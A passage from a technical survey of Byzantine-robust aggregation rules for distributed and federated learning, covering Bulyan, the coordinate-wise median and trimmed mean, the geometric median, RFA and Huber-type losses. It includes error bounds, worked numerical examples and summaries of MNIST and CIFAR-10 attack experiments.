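El Mhamdi and colleagues also claim that Bulyan inherits (α, f)-Byzantine resilience from its base rule. Their proof treats the output as an average of β whole vectors, although the values averaged in different coordinates can come from different vectors. They also say that the base rule always receives at least 2f + 3 vectors, but the last of the n − 2f selections has only 2f + 1 to choose from. Krum can then select one of f identical Byzantine vectors, however far they are from the honest ones. With f = 1, Krum counts no neighbours and selects the vector from the worker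 with the smallest identifier.

The bound for each coordinate does not depend on which vectors the first phase selects, since at most f of them can be Byzantine. Squaring this bound and adding over all coordinates gives ‖E F − ∇Q‖ ≤ 3√(n − f)·σ. Condition (i) of resilience therefore holds whenever 3√(n − f)·σ < ‖∇Q‖. The same guarantee would hold if the server chose the θ vectors at random, so the evidence for using the first phase is experimental.

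### Multi-Bulyan

*Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) sets θ = n − 2f − 2, which leaves 2f + 3 vectors for the last selection, as Krum requires. With this θ and the smallest permitted n, β falls to 1, so the second phase no longer averages anything. The paper's proof still refers to n − 2f repetitions. Both values of θ remain in use. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) selects n − 2f − 2 vectors, while *FedGraM* (2025) selects n − 2f.

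The 2019 paper's main proposal is multi-Bulyan, which replaces Krum with Multi-Krum to reduce noise. In each repetition, the server finds the winner among the k remaining vectors, averages the k − f − 2 best, and removes only the winner. Then, for each coordinate, it takes the median of the winners and averages the β Multi-Krum averages nearest that median. The paper claims strong resilience for this rule, citing the 2018 bound.

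That bound does not carry over, because a Byzantine vector can now affect every value available to the second phase. With seven workers and f = 1, the three repetitions average the best four of seven vectors, the best three of six and the best two of five. If a Byzantine vector ranks fourth at first and moves up one place each time a winner is removed, it never wins but is included in all three averages. At least a quarter of its hidden error then reaches the output, and that error can still grow like √d.

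The accuracy tests could not have revealed this, because they included no attack. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, multi-Bulyan was almost as accurate as averaging and more accurate than the coordinate-wise median, with 11 workers and f = 2. With up to 15 workers and models of 10 million parameters, it also ran faster on a graphics processor than PyTorch's median.

### Brute and the 2018 experiments

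El Mhamdi and colleagues compared Bulyan with three other rules. One is Brute, which returns the average of the tightest group of n − f vectors and needs only n ≥ 2f + 1. They prove it resilient when 2f times the expected distance between two honest gradients is less than (n − f)‖∇Q‖. With 57 workers and f = 27, honest gradients can therefore be up to about 56% of the true gradient's norm apart on average, a much milder condition than Krum's. But Brute would have to check about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ groups at each step, which would take more than five months at a billion groups per second.

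Another is "GeoMed", which is actually the medoid, the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others. The geometric median can be any point in space, so these results provide little information about it.

The attacks used the hidden coordinate described above. The MNIST network has about 80,000 parameters and the CIFAR-10 network about a million.

| Test | Rule | Honest + Byzantine workers | Outcome |
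|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, attack in first 50 rounds only | Krum, medoid | 30 + 27 | No recovery in the next 950 rounds |
| MNIST, attack in first 50 rounds only | Brute | 6 + 5 | Trained successfully |
| CIFAR-10, attack throughout | Krum | 21 + 18 | Accuracy fell 33% by round 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, attack throughout | Medoid | 21 + 18 | No useful model |
| CIFAR-10, attack throughout | Brute | 6 + 5 | Kept its accuracy |
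| MNIST, initial learning rate 1 | Krum, medoid | 30 + 9 | No useful model |
| MNIST, initial learning rate 1 | Bulyan | 30 + 9 | Matched the honest average |
| CIFAR-10, initial learning rate 0.25 | Bulyan | 30 + 9 | Unaffected |

Bulyan was tested in an easier setting than the one that produced Krum's worst results. Only 23% of the workers were Byzantine, compared with 46% or 47% in the earlier tests, because Bulyan cannot handle more. By the earlier score calculation, attackers can hide an error of about 1.3√d·s from Krum with 30 honest and 9 Byzantine workers, compared with 5.2√d·s with 30 and 27. Bulyan wins the fair comparison, in which every rule is tested with 30 honest and 9 Byzantine workers, but on MNIST its advantage depends on the learning rate. When El Mhamdi and colleagues lowered the rate from 1 to 0.2, Krum and the medoid withstood the attack but learned more slowly.

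Brute also had an advantage because its workers used batches of 256 images, while the others used 83 or 128, so there was less noise to hide an error in. In a supplementary CIFAR-10 test with a higher learning rate, Brute failed as well. The paper also claims that a single Byzantine worker can ruin any of the earlier rules. The score calculation supports this for Krum in principle, but all of these tests had at least five attackers.

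Without an attack, Bulyan makes nearly as much progress per round as averaging if batches are large enough. With 39 workers and f = 9, its accuracy approached that of averaging at about 24 images per batch on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10. But Bulyan requires more computation. Damaskinos and colleagues measured a 43% overhead over ordinary TensorFlow, compared with 19% for Multi-Krum.

Later work found weaknesses that Bulyan shares with Krum. According to *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), attacks designed for Krum can transfer to Bulyan because Bulyan uses Krum to select candidates. *SpectralKrum* (2025) reports that this first phase is also sensitive to differences between clients' data. Bulyan has had mixed results against backdoors, which train a model to misclassify inputs containing a small trigger. In *LiBRA* (2026), a one-pixel trigger succeeded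 against Bulyan about 10% of the time in two settings and 53% in a third.

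## Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

Bulyan limits the error in each coordinate, but only after a costly first phase, and it tolerates slightly less than a quarter of the workers being Byzantine. Two simpler rules skip the first phase. They treat each coordinate as a separate list of n numbers, one from each worker, and can handle any Byzantine minority:

- The coordinate-wise median returns the middle value of each list. If n is even, it returns the average of the two middle values.
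- The coordinate-wise trimmed mean removes the βn largest and βn smallest values from each list and averages the rest. The server chooses the trimmed fraction β in advance, and β must be at least the Byzantine fraction δ.

Sorting the lists takes on the order of dn log n operations. A selection algorithm finds the medians in about nd operations on average, the same order as averaging, whereas Krum needs n²d. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* notes that coordinate-wise rules also suit large systems, which often divide the parameters among several servers, because each server can apply the rule to its own share. Krum needs distances between whole vectors, so the servers would have to exchange information.

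In the seven-number example, the median is 1.3. The trimmed mean drops two values at each end and averages the remaining 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6 to get 1.33. Sending 1.7 instead of 10, which helped the attackers against Krum, makes no difference here because any two values above 1.6 produce the same outputs. If the attackers send very low values instead, the median is 1.0 and the trimmed mean is 0.93. Raising an input never lowers either output, so these are the highest and lowest outputs the attackers can produce. Two attackers can therefore cause an error of at most 0.16 with the median and 0.21 with the trimmed mean, compared with 0.46 against Krum.

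### Why each coordinate stays within the honest range

If honest workers are a majority, the median of a coordinate lies between the smallest and largest honest values. When the number of workers n is odd and the median is itself a Byzantine value, there are (n − 1)/2 values on each side of it. At most (n − 3)/2 of the remaining values are Byzantine, so each side contains at least one honest value.

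The trimmed mean has the same property when the server removes at least f values from each end. A Byzantine value above every honest value is among the f largest, so the rule removes it. The rule also removes any Byzantine value below every honest value, because it is among the f smallest. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) notes that this argument holds for Byzantine values of any size.

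The median's error in a coordinate is therefore at most the largest honest error in that coordinate. The square of that largest error is at most the sum of the n − f squared honest errors, so summing over coordinates bounds the median's expected squared error by (n − f)σ². *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* concludes that the median is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient whenever √(n − f) · σ < ‖∇Q‖. With 25 workers and f = 5, the noise can be up to 22% of the gradient's norm, compared with 9% under Krum's theorem.

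The output vector can still be unlike anything an honest worker sent. Suppose three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each coordinate has two zeros and a one, so the median is (0, 0, 0) and the model doesn't change, even though no worker is Byzantine and the average gradient is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The coordinates of any weighted average of the three vectors add up to 1, so the median isn't a weighted average of them. Such disagreement is more likely when clients hold different data, which a later section covers.

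### How the error depends on data and workers

The bound √(n − f) · σ grows with the number of workers, but Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that extra honest workers help. In their setting, each honest worker holds N i.i.d. samples and, in every round, sends the gradient of its average loss over all of them. The goal is to find θ*, the parameters with the lowest expected loss Q on new data from the same distribution.

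If d is fixed and we ignore constants and logarithms, the errors for a strongly convex loss are of order:

- δ/√N + 1/√(nN) for the trimmed mean, with β proportional to δ;
- δ/√N + 1/√(nN) + 1/N for the median.

The term δ/√N is the bias that attackers can add. Honest gradients, each computed from N samples, differ by about 1/√N, and a fraction δ of the workers can move the output by roughly δ times that spread. Adding workers doesn't reduce this term if the Byzantine fraction stays the same.

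The term 1/√(nN) is ordinary sampling error, which would remain even if one trusted machine averaged all nN samples. A matching lower bound, covered later, shows that no method can improve on these two terms.

The last term, 1/N, arises because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean, which biases the median even without attackers. Averaging over more samples makes each worker's gradient less skewed and less spread out. Each effect contributes a factor of 1/√N, so the bias shrinks as 1/N.

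The proof for the median uses percentiles. Attackers can shift the middle of the list by at most about 100δ percentage points among the honest values. Chance shifts it by a fraction of the list of order 1/√n, and skewness by a fraction of order 1/√N. Near the centre of a normal distribution, a shift of one percentage point changes the value by about 0.025 standard deviations. One standard deviation here is of order 1/√N, so multiplying it by each shift gives the three terms.

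Which term dominates depends on the setting:

| Setting | Attack, δ/√N | Sampling, 1/√(nN) | Asymmetry, 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 workers, 1,500 samples each, δ = 5% | 0.0013 | 0.0041 | 0.0007 |
| 40 workers, 1,500 samples each, δ = 20% | 0.0052 | 0.0041 | 0.0007 |
| 1,000 workers, 20 samples each, δ = 5% | 0.0112 | 0.0071 | 0.0500 |

These figures leave out constants, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The error from attacks exceeds the sampling error once δ is above 1/√n, which is about 16% for 40 workers. The error from asymmetry exceeds the sampling error when there are more workers than samples per worker, as is common when the workers are phones. In that case, the trimmed mean has a better guarantee than the median.

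### Assumptions and the cost of many parameters

The median's guarantee assumes that individual gradients have bounded variance and that the absolute skewness of each coordinate X, E|X − EX|³ / Var(X)^(3/2), is at most S. The trimmed mean's guarantee requires sub-exponential gradients, meaning that very large values are at least as rare as under an exponential distribution.

The trimmed mean needs the stronger assumption because its proof depends on the worst honest worker. In one coordinate, let t be the error of the honest average and s the largest honest error. Yin and colleagues start from the sum of the honest errors, subtract at most 2βn that the rule trims, and add at most βn from surviving Byzantine values. Each of these errors is at most s, so

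|trimmed mean − true value| ≤ (t + 3βs) / (1 − 2β).

If gradients often took huge values, s could be huge too. The bound also grows without limit as β approaches ½, but the rule's error never exceeds s because its output stays within the range of honest values. When β is above 20%, s is the tighter bound.

For the trimmed mean, the only condition on the Byzantine fraction is δ ≤ β < ½. The median does not need to know δ, but its theorem requires

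δ + √( d · log(1 + nN·L̂·D) / (n(1 − δ)) ) + 0.4748 · S/√N < ½,

where L̂ measures how quickly gradients change with θ, and D is the diameter of the allowed set of parameters.

This condition is hard to satisfy when d is large, because n must exceed 4d times the logarithm. The paper's experiment used 40 workers to train logistic regression on MNIST, which has about 7,850 parameters. With 60,000 samples in total and L̂·D = 1, the theorem would need about 345,000 workers, more than there are samples.

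The skewness term can also be restrictive. For linear regression with random features of ±1, Yin and colleagues show that S is at most 480, which would require more than 207,000 samples per worker. But their proof bounds the skewness by the square root of a ratio that is at most 480, so S is at most about 22, and about 430 samples per worker are enough for this term.

The number of parameters also affects the error. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, write it out:

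| | Attack | Sampling | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | δ√d/√N | d/√(nN) | √d/N |
| Trimmed mean | δd/√N | d/√(nN) | none |
| Lower bound for any method | δ/√N | √d/√(nN) | none |

With 7,850 parameters, the median's attack term is about 89 times the lower bound, and the trimmed mean's is 7,850 times the lower bound. Part of this gap comes from the method of proof. The workers reuse their data and attackers can adapt to it, so the bound must hold for every θ at once. To show this, the proof checks a fine grid of points, and the number of points grows exponentially with d.

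### From an accurate gradient to a trained model

Let Δ be the largest distance between the aggregated gradient and the true one over all allowed θ. Yin and colleagues use a learning rate of 1/L, where L limits how fast ∇Q changes, and obtain three results:

- If Q is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least λ in every direction, then after T rounds ‖θ_T − θ*‖ ≤ (1 − λ/(L + λ))^T · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ + 2Δ/λ. The initial error shrinks geometrically, and an error of up to 2Δ/λ remains.
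- If Q is only convex, then after L‖θ₀ − θ*‖/Δ rounds the loss exceeds its minimum by at most 16‖θ₀ − θ*‖Δ · (1 + Δ/(2L)).
- If Q is not convex, then within 2L(Q(θ₀) − Q(θ*))/Δ² rounds, training visits at least one point where ‖∇Q‖ ≤ √2·Δ.

The last two results also assume that the allowed set is large enough to contain the whole path of training.

Like Krum's convergence theorem, the non-convex guarantee allows training to end at a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some direction. Yin and colleagues' 2019 paper shows that attackers can make a saddle point behave like a local minimum even when the server uses a robust rule. The paper proposes adding large enough random perturbations to the parameters to overcome the attackers' influence, then checking whether the model moves away from the saddle point.

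### Combining finished models in one round

Yin and colleagues also analyse a method in which workers communicate with the server only once, rather than in every round as in gradient methods. Each worker trains a model to completion on its own data and sends the parameters to the server, which takes their coordinate-wise median.

For quadratic losses, the error has the same three terms as that of the median-based gradient method. The condition on δ now depends on d only through its logarithm, because the proof covers one set of finished models instead of every θ that training might reach. Each worker's loss must be strongly convex, which in linear regression generally requires each worker to have at least as many samples as parameters. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks. Their losses usually have many minima, so two honest workers can finish with very different parameters.

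*Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a compromise for convex problems. In each round, workers send gradients and a trusted machine takes their median or trimmed mean. The trusted machine then adjusts the loss on its own data so that its gradient at the current point equals the aggregated one, and minimises the adjusted loss. Each round makes more progress than a single gradient step, and the error depends on δ, n and N in the same way. The trusted machine must hold honest data that resemble the other machines' data.

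### The MNIST experiments

Yin and colleagues divided the 60,000 MNIST training images randomly among the workers. In the two gradient tests, Byzantine workers replaced each label y with 9 − y and then followed the protocol. In the one-round test, the Byzantine workers used random labels.

| Model | Honest + Byzantine workers | Average, no attack | Average, attack | Median, attack | Trimmed mean, attack |
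|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 38 + 2 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional network | 9 + 1 | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |
| Logistic regression, one round | 9 + 1 | 91.8% | 83.7% | 89.0% | Not tested |

Both rules recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the tests were easy. The attackers only poisoned their data, two of the three tests had a single attacker, and the server set β to exactly the Byzantine fraction. The tables don't include results for the robust rules without an attack, so we can't tell how much of the median's 6.9-point loss on the convolutional network came from the attacker and how much from the rule.

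### Choosing how much to trim

The trimmed mean needs an upper bound on f, and a bound that is too low can leave attackers' values in the average. In the seven-number example, trimming one value at each end leaves one of the 10s, and the output is 3.0. The attackers could make the output arbitrarily large by sending larger numbers. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) uses the trimmed mean as its example of a rule that can fail completely when the server underestimates f.

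Overestimating f does much less harm than underestimating it, because it wastes data but does not let attackers control the result. Trimming three values from each end of the seven leaves only the median, 1.3. With many honest workers and normally distributed gradients, the median has about 57% more variance than the average.

The estimate is harder in federated learning, where the clients change from round to round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) stresses that protection depends on the Byzantine share among participating clients rather than in the whole population. In the earlier example, with ten clients drawn from a population that is 20% Byzantine, trimming two values at each end matches the average number of attackers, but about 32% of rounds have more than two. Trimming four at each end, the most possible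 with ten clients, is too little only in the 3% of rounds with at least five attackers.

### Averaging the values around the median

The median uses only one or two values from each list. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* proposes mean-around-median, which averages the n − f values nearest to the median in each coordinate. Bulyan's second phase works the same way but averages fewer values. In the seven-number example, the five values nearest to 1.3 are the honest ones, so the output is their mean, 1.14.

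Unlike the trimmed mean, this rule can include values outside the honest range. If both attackers send 1.89, one of these values replaces 0.7 in the average because 1.89 is closer to the median. The output becomes 1.38, an error of 0.24, which is larger than any error two attackers can cause with the median. The proved bound is also worse, at √(10(n − f)) · σ instead of √(n − f) · σ.

*Phocas* (2018) instead averages the n − f values nearest to the trimmed mean, and its bound on the expected squared error is much lower. With 25 workers and f = 5, the bound is 10.4 times the variance of one honest gradient, compared with 200 times for mean-around-median. Both bounds are higher than the expected squared error of using one honest worker's gradient, though the actual errors may be much smaller.

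### When every worker has some corrupted values

The proof for the median treats each coordinate separately, so unlike Krum's, it still holds when the corrupted values in different coordinates come from different workers. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* assumes only that each coordinate has at most f corrupted values, with f < n/2. Faulty memory or an attacker on the network could cause this kind of corruption, which mean-around-median and Phocas also tolerate.

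The paper tested this with 20 workers on MNIST. In one test, an attacker flipped four bits in one of the 20 workers' values in each of the first 1,000 coordinates. In another, the parameters were spread over 20 servers, and an attacker at one server multiplied each incoming value by −10²⁰ with probability 0.05%. Training succeeded in both tests only with the median and mean-around-median.

Mean-around-median also failed in the second test when the server set f to 2. The network has about 118,000 parameters, so each server handles about 5,900. At the stated probability, three or more of the 20 values in some coordinate will be corrupted about once every few 500-round runs, and a single enormous value in the average is enough to ruin the model.

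The median did worse in a test with six fully Byzantine workers, each sending the sum of the honest gradients multiplied by −10²⁰. Mean-around-median trained as if there were no attack, while the median reached a poor solution. Six extreme values on one side move the median of all 20 values to between the fourth and fifth of the 14 honest ones. If the honest values are normally distributed, the median shifts by about 0.56 standard deviations, enough to reverse the update in any coordinate where the honest average is smaller than the shift. The batches contained only 32 images, so the noise was probably large enough for this to happen often.

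## Geometric median and median of means

Unlike the coordinate-wise median, which handles each parameter separately, the geometric median treats each gradient as one point in d-dimensional space. It returns the point z with the smallest total distance to all the gradients, Σ ‖z − gᵢ‖. *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation* (Minsker and Strawn, 2023) traces the idea back to Fermat and Torricelli and notes that the point is unique unless all the vectors lie on a straight line. For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so it returns 1.3 in the seven-number example.

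Small changes to the definition give three other rules. Squaring the distances gives the mean. Measuring distance as the sum of absolute coordinate differences gives the coordinate-wise median. Requiring z to be one of the received vectors gives the medoid from the Bulyan experiments.

Suppose three honest workers send (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2), and a Byzantine worker sends (10, 10). The mean of the honest workers' vectors is (1.33, 0.67).

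| Rule | Output | Distance from the honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (3.5, 3) | 3.18 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 1) | 0.75 |
| Geometric median | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.67 |
| Medoid | (0, 2) | 1.89 |

If the Byzantine worker sends (1000, 1000) instead, only the mean changes.

The geometric median is always a weighted average of the received vectors. For the honest vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), it returns their mean, whereas the coordinate-wise median returns the zero vector.

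### Why distant vectors have limited influence

Moving z towards a vector reduces the distance to it at the same rate however far away the vector is. In effect, each vector pulls z with the same force, and the geometric median is where the forces balance. The mean minimizes squared distances, so a vector's pull grows with its distance, and one worker can move the mean anywhere.

This bounds the error. Suppose all n − f honest vectors lie within distance r of some point c, and z is at distance D > r from c.

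1. Seen from z, every honest vector lies in nearly the same direction as c. Each pulls z towards c with a force of at least √(1 − r²/D²).
2. The Byzantine vectors can pull the other way with a total force of at most f.
3. The forces balance only if (n − f) · √(1 − r²/D²) ≤ f, which gives D ≤ r · (1 − δ)/√(1 − 2δ).

The bound is finite for every δ below one half, so the breakdown point is one half. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) uses a version with the larger factor 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ). The two factors are 1.03 and 2.67 when 20% of the workers are Byzantine, and 1.34 and 6 when 40% are.

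In high dimensions, r is roughly the noise of a whole gradient, and attackers can concentrate their error in one coordinate. Suppose the honest noise σ is spread evenly over many coordinates and all f attackers send vectors far out along a single axis. The geometric median then shifts along that axis by about σδ/√(1 − 2δ), which is 0.26σ with 25 workers and f = 5. For the image classifier with a typical noise of 12.9, the shift is about 3.3, or 333 standard deviations of the attacked coordinate. The coordinate-wise median would limit the typical shift in that coordinate to about 0.3 standard deviations. The geometric median therefore shares Krum's weakness to hidden errors, though in a milder form.

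### Averaging in groups first

Chen and colleagues do not apply the geometric median directly to the workers' gradients. In their method, Byzantine gradient descent, the server divides the n workers into k equal groups before training. In each round it then does the following:

1. Average the gradients within each group.
2. Take the geometric median of the k group averages.
3. Use the result as the gradient for the next step.

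This estimator is called the median of means. It reduces to the ordinary average when k = 1 and to the geometric median when k = n.

Averaging n/k honest gradients divides their variance by n/k, but a single Byzantine worker can move its group's average anywhere. In the worst case, the f Byzantine workers are in f different groups, so the method requires f < k/2. With 30 workers in 10 groups of three, the noise of an honest group average is 58% of one worker's noise, but the method tolerates only four Byzantine workers, compared with 14 without grouping. If five Byzantine workers are assigned to groups at random, there is about a 43% chance that they land in five different groups, which is enough to break the method.

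The next table shows what happens when two of the 30 workers are Byzantine.

| Groups | Workers per group | Most bad workers tolerated | Error bound, f = 2 | Estimated shift, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 14 | 1.00σ | 0.07σ |
| 15 | 2 | 7 | 0.72σ | 0.11σ |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 0.60σ | 0.15σ |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.52σ | 0.26σ |

The error bound multiplies r, the typical noise of a group average, by (1 − δ)/√(1 − 2δ), where δ is the fraction of spoiled groups. This bound suggests that grouping helps, but the last column estimates how far the attackers can shift the output when honest noise is spread evenly over many coordinates. The same balance of forces gives a shift of about σf/√(n(k − 2f)), which increases as the groups get larger. A bad worker in a group of five controls the pull of the whole group, and this increases the shift more than the lower noise reduces it.

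Grouping is more useful when gradients are skewed. Minsker and Strawn split the error of the median of means into random error and bias caused by skewness. Larger groups reduce this bias, just as larger samples do for the coordinate-wise median. Bucketing, which a later section covers, also averages in groups.

### The convergence theorem

Chen and colleagues prove that their method converges under these conditions:

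- The loss Q is strongly convex with constant λ, and L limits how fast its gradient changes.
- All data are i.i.d., with N samples per worker.
- Gradients of individual samples are sub-exponential at the optimum θ*. The same holds for the difference between a sample's gradients at θ and at θ*, divided by the distance between these points.
- The allowed set of parameters is bounded, and averaged sample gradients change at a limited rate across it.
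- The number of groups k is at least 2(1 + ε)f for some fixed ε > 0, and each group holds at least about d · log(nN/k) samples.

With a learning rate of λ/(2L²), the error after t rounds is, with high probability, at most

‖θₜ − θ*‖ ≤ (½ + ½√(1 − λ²/(4L²)))ᵗ · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ + c · √(dk/(nN)),

where c is a constant. If k is proportional to f, the error falls to the order of √(df/(nN)) after about log(nN) rounds.

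Chen and colleagues check the conditions for linear regression with independent, normally distributed features, where λ = L = 1. Each round then multiplies the initial error by at most 0.933, so the theorem guarantees a thousandfold reduction after about 100 rounds. With exact gradients and the same learning rate, the error would halve each round and 10 rounds would be enough.

The proof shows that most group averages of honest data lie close to the true gradient simultaneously for every allowed θ. At most f groups contain a Byzantine worker in any round, so the geometric median stays close too. This argument doesn't depend on which workers are Byzantine, so the theorem holds even if the attacker controls a different set of f workers in each round.

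The bound is weaker than Yin and colleagues' bound for the coordinate-wise median when few workers are Byzantine. It is of order √(δd/N), while the median's attack term is δ√(d/N), so at δ = 5% it is about 4.5 times larger, ignoring constants. The sample requirement is easier to meet, but for logistic regression on MNIST with f = 2 and k = 5, it is still about 450,000 samples if its constant is 1, and only 60,000 are available.

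Chen and colleagues say that the factor √f may not be fundamental, and that the trade-off between tolerance and error may come from their proof. Minsker and Strawn's results support this for data without attackers. Earlier bounds for the median of means multiplied the total noise by about √k. For several broad classes of distributions, Minsker and Strawn's bounds apply this factor only to the noise in the noisiest direction, which is a small fraction of the total when noise is spread over many directions.

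### Weiszfeld's iteration

No general formula gives the geometric median directly, but the balance of forces suggests a way to compute it. Setting the sum of the pulls to zero and solving for z gives

z = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/‖z − gᵢ‖.

The weights depend on z, so Weiszfeld's algorithm starts with a guess for z, computes the weights, takes the weighted average as the next guess, and repeats. Each iteration takes about nd operations, the same order as averaging.

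In the example with four vectors, the first three iterations from the mean (3.5, 3) give (2.55, 1.73), (2.14, 1.34) and (1.91, 1.28), approaching the geometric median at (1.33, 1.33). By the third iteration, the Byzantine vector has 6% of the weight, compared with 25% in the ordinary average.

Weiszfeld's iteration becomes unstable when z is very close to a received vector, because it divides by the distance between them. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, replace any distance below a small number ν with ν. They prove that after t iterations, the weighted average distance to the received vectors exceeds its minimum by at most 2‖z₀ − z*‖²/(νt) + ν/2, where z₀ is the starting point and z* is the geometric median. In their tests, three to five iterations were enough to reach a good solution.

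However, using a fixed number of iterations weakens the worst-case guarantee. Suppose a quarter of the vectors are bad and lie together at a large distance M from the honest ones. Starting from the average, three iterations still leave z about M/82 from the honest vectors, and the attackers can make M as large as they like.

The server can avoid this by iterating until z is accurate. Minsker and Strawn give a stopping test, computed from the received vectors, that guarantees z is within a chosen distance of the exact geometric median. Chen and colleagues instead discard group averages whose norm exceeds a threshold, then compute an approximate median.

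### Robust federated aggregation

Pillutla and colleagues designed their method, robust federated aggregation (RFA), for systems that hide each client's update from the server. In these systems, a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation reveals only a weighted average of the updates. Krum and the coordinate-wise median need the individual vectors, but each Weiszfeld iteration needs only an average:

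1. The server sends its current guess z to the clients.
2. Each client measures the distance from z to its own trained model and calculates its weight. Clients with more data get proportionally more weight.
3. The protocol returns the weighted average, which becomes the next guess.

RFA repeats this three times per round, so it needs about three times as much communication as federated averaging. It does not require the number of Byzantine clients as an input.

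This protection is narrower than full Byzantine robustness because a corrupted client may submit any model but must then keep it fixed and calculate its weights honestly. A client that lies about its weight can still move the average, and Pillutla and colleagues state that no rule built from secure averages alone can prevent this. If the server can see every update, it can run the iteration itself, without this restriction or the extra communication.

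Their convergence theorem covers least-squares regression with i.i.d. data and less than half the clients corrupted. It also requires enough clients per round to make a corrupted majority unlikely. For 25% corruption and 3.3 million rounds, they put this number at about 700. For 2,000 rounds, the same formula gives about 450. With a fixed number of local steps, some error remains, and the bound on it does not shrink as more clients take part.

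The experiments fall outside these conditions. One used handwritten characters from 1,000 people, with about 100 clients per round, and the other used the lines of 628 roles in Shakespeare's plays, with about 31 per round. Each writer or role was a separate client, so the data were not i.i.d. Pillutla and colleagues corrupted up to 25% of the data, weighted by client size, and ran each test five times.

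In the milder attack, corrupted clients trained on negative images or reversed text. RFA with a linear model did better than federated averaging, but the two performed similarly with neural networks. In the stronger attack, corrupted clients sent models designed to reverse the sign of the average. RFA converged, while federated averaging diverged in every setting except the Shakespeare model with 1% corruption, where only about 5% of rounds included a corrupted client. With little or no corruption, RFA needed as many rounds as federated averaging but three times the communication.

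The stronger attack targets the average specifically, so these results say little about attackers who know that the server uses a geometric median.

### Changing the loss on distances

The geometric median limits the influence of every vector, including honest vectors close to the centre. Zhao, Yu and Wan (2023), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, minimise a sum of Huber losses instead. For a vector at distance x from z, the loss is

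x²/2 if x ≤ τ, and τx − τ²/2 if x > τ.

A vector's pull on the result grows with its distance up to the threshold τ and then stays constant. If every vector lies within τ of the mean, the result is the mean. As τ approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric median. RFA's smoothed iteration minimises a rescaled Huber loss with τ = ν, and Pillutla and colleagues set ν to 10⁻⁶.

A larger τ reduces the error when there is no attack but gives attackers more influence. In the seven-number example, Huber aggregation with τ = 1 returns 1.54 when both attackers send 10, an error of 0.40, compared with 0.16 for the geometric median. Without the attackers, Huber aggregation would return the honest mean of 1.14, while the median would return 1.1.

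Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, remove the constant pull of distant vectors. Their loss for a vector at distance x is x²/2 up to τ and τ²/2 beyond it, so vectors farther away than τ have no pull. With τ = 1, the minimum in the seven-number example is at 1.14, the exact honest mean. Attackers can still shift the result by staying within the threshold. If both send 2.3, this rule and Huber aggregation return 1.47.

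Unlike the Huber loss, the truncated quadratic can have several local minima, so the result depends more on the starting point and τ. With τ = 1, for example, an iteration that starts at 10 stays there because the honest values are too far away to affect it. Wang and colleagues estimate τ from coordinate-wise medians, the typical deviations from them, and an upper bound on f.

They tested the rules on MNIST with 20 clients, five of them Byzantine, and ran each rule for ten iterations per round. They assigned half the training data to clients by label, so the clients' data differed considerably. The table shows average test accuracy.

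| Attack | RFA | Huber | Truncated quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flipping | 21.6% | 9.8% | 95.8% |
| Inner product manipulation | 92.6% | 32.3% | 96.3% |
| A Little Is Enough | 93.4% | 95.9% | 95.0% |
| Label flipping | 96.8% | 97.2% | 96.3% |

The truncated quadratic's advantage comes from the first two attacks. Inner product manipulation sends a multiple of the honest average. Wang and colleagues deliberately made these malicious vectors larger than the honest ones, and a rule that ignores distant vectors handles them well. Huber aggregation did slightly better against the other two attacks. Wang and colleagues also prove the same robustness coefficient for both rules, so the theory does not favor either one.

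## Common measures for comparing aggregation rules

Since 2021, researchers have proposed several measures for comparing aggregation rules, including the robustness coefficient. Each measure bounds the distance between a rule's output and the average of the honest vectors, relative to the spread of those vectors. None involves the loss or the learning rate, so a coefficient derived once for a rule can be used in any convergence theorem that takes that coefficient. The Huber and truncated-quadratic rules have the same proven bound on the robustness coefficient.

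### Why the original guarantees are hard to compare

Krum's theorem bounds the angle between the expected output and the true gradient, while the theorems for the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the median of means bound the distance between the trained model and the best one. The theorems also use different assumptions about the noise. They therefore don't establish whether Krum with 25 workers is more or less robust than the trimmed mean.

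Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that some proofs require noise that never exceeds a fixed size, which rules out even normally distributed noise. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) complain of "wildly varying assumptions" and argue that these assumptions also hid failures, because nobody tested the rules on noise that violated them.

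### An error proportional to the Byzantine fraction

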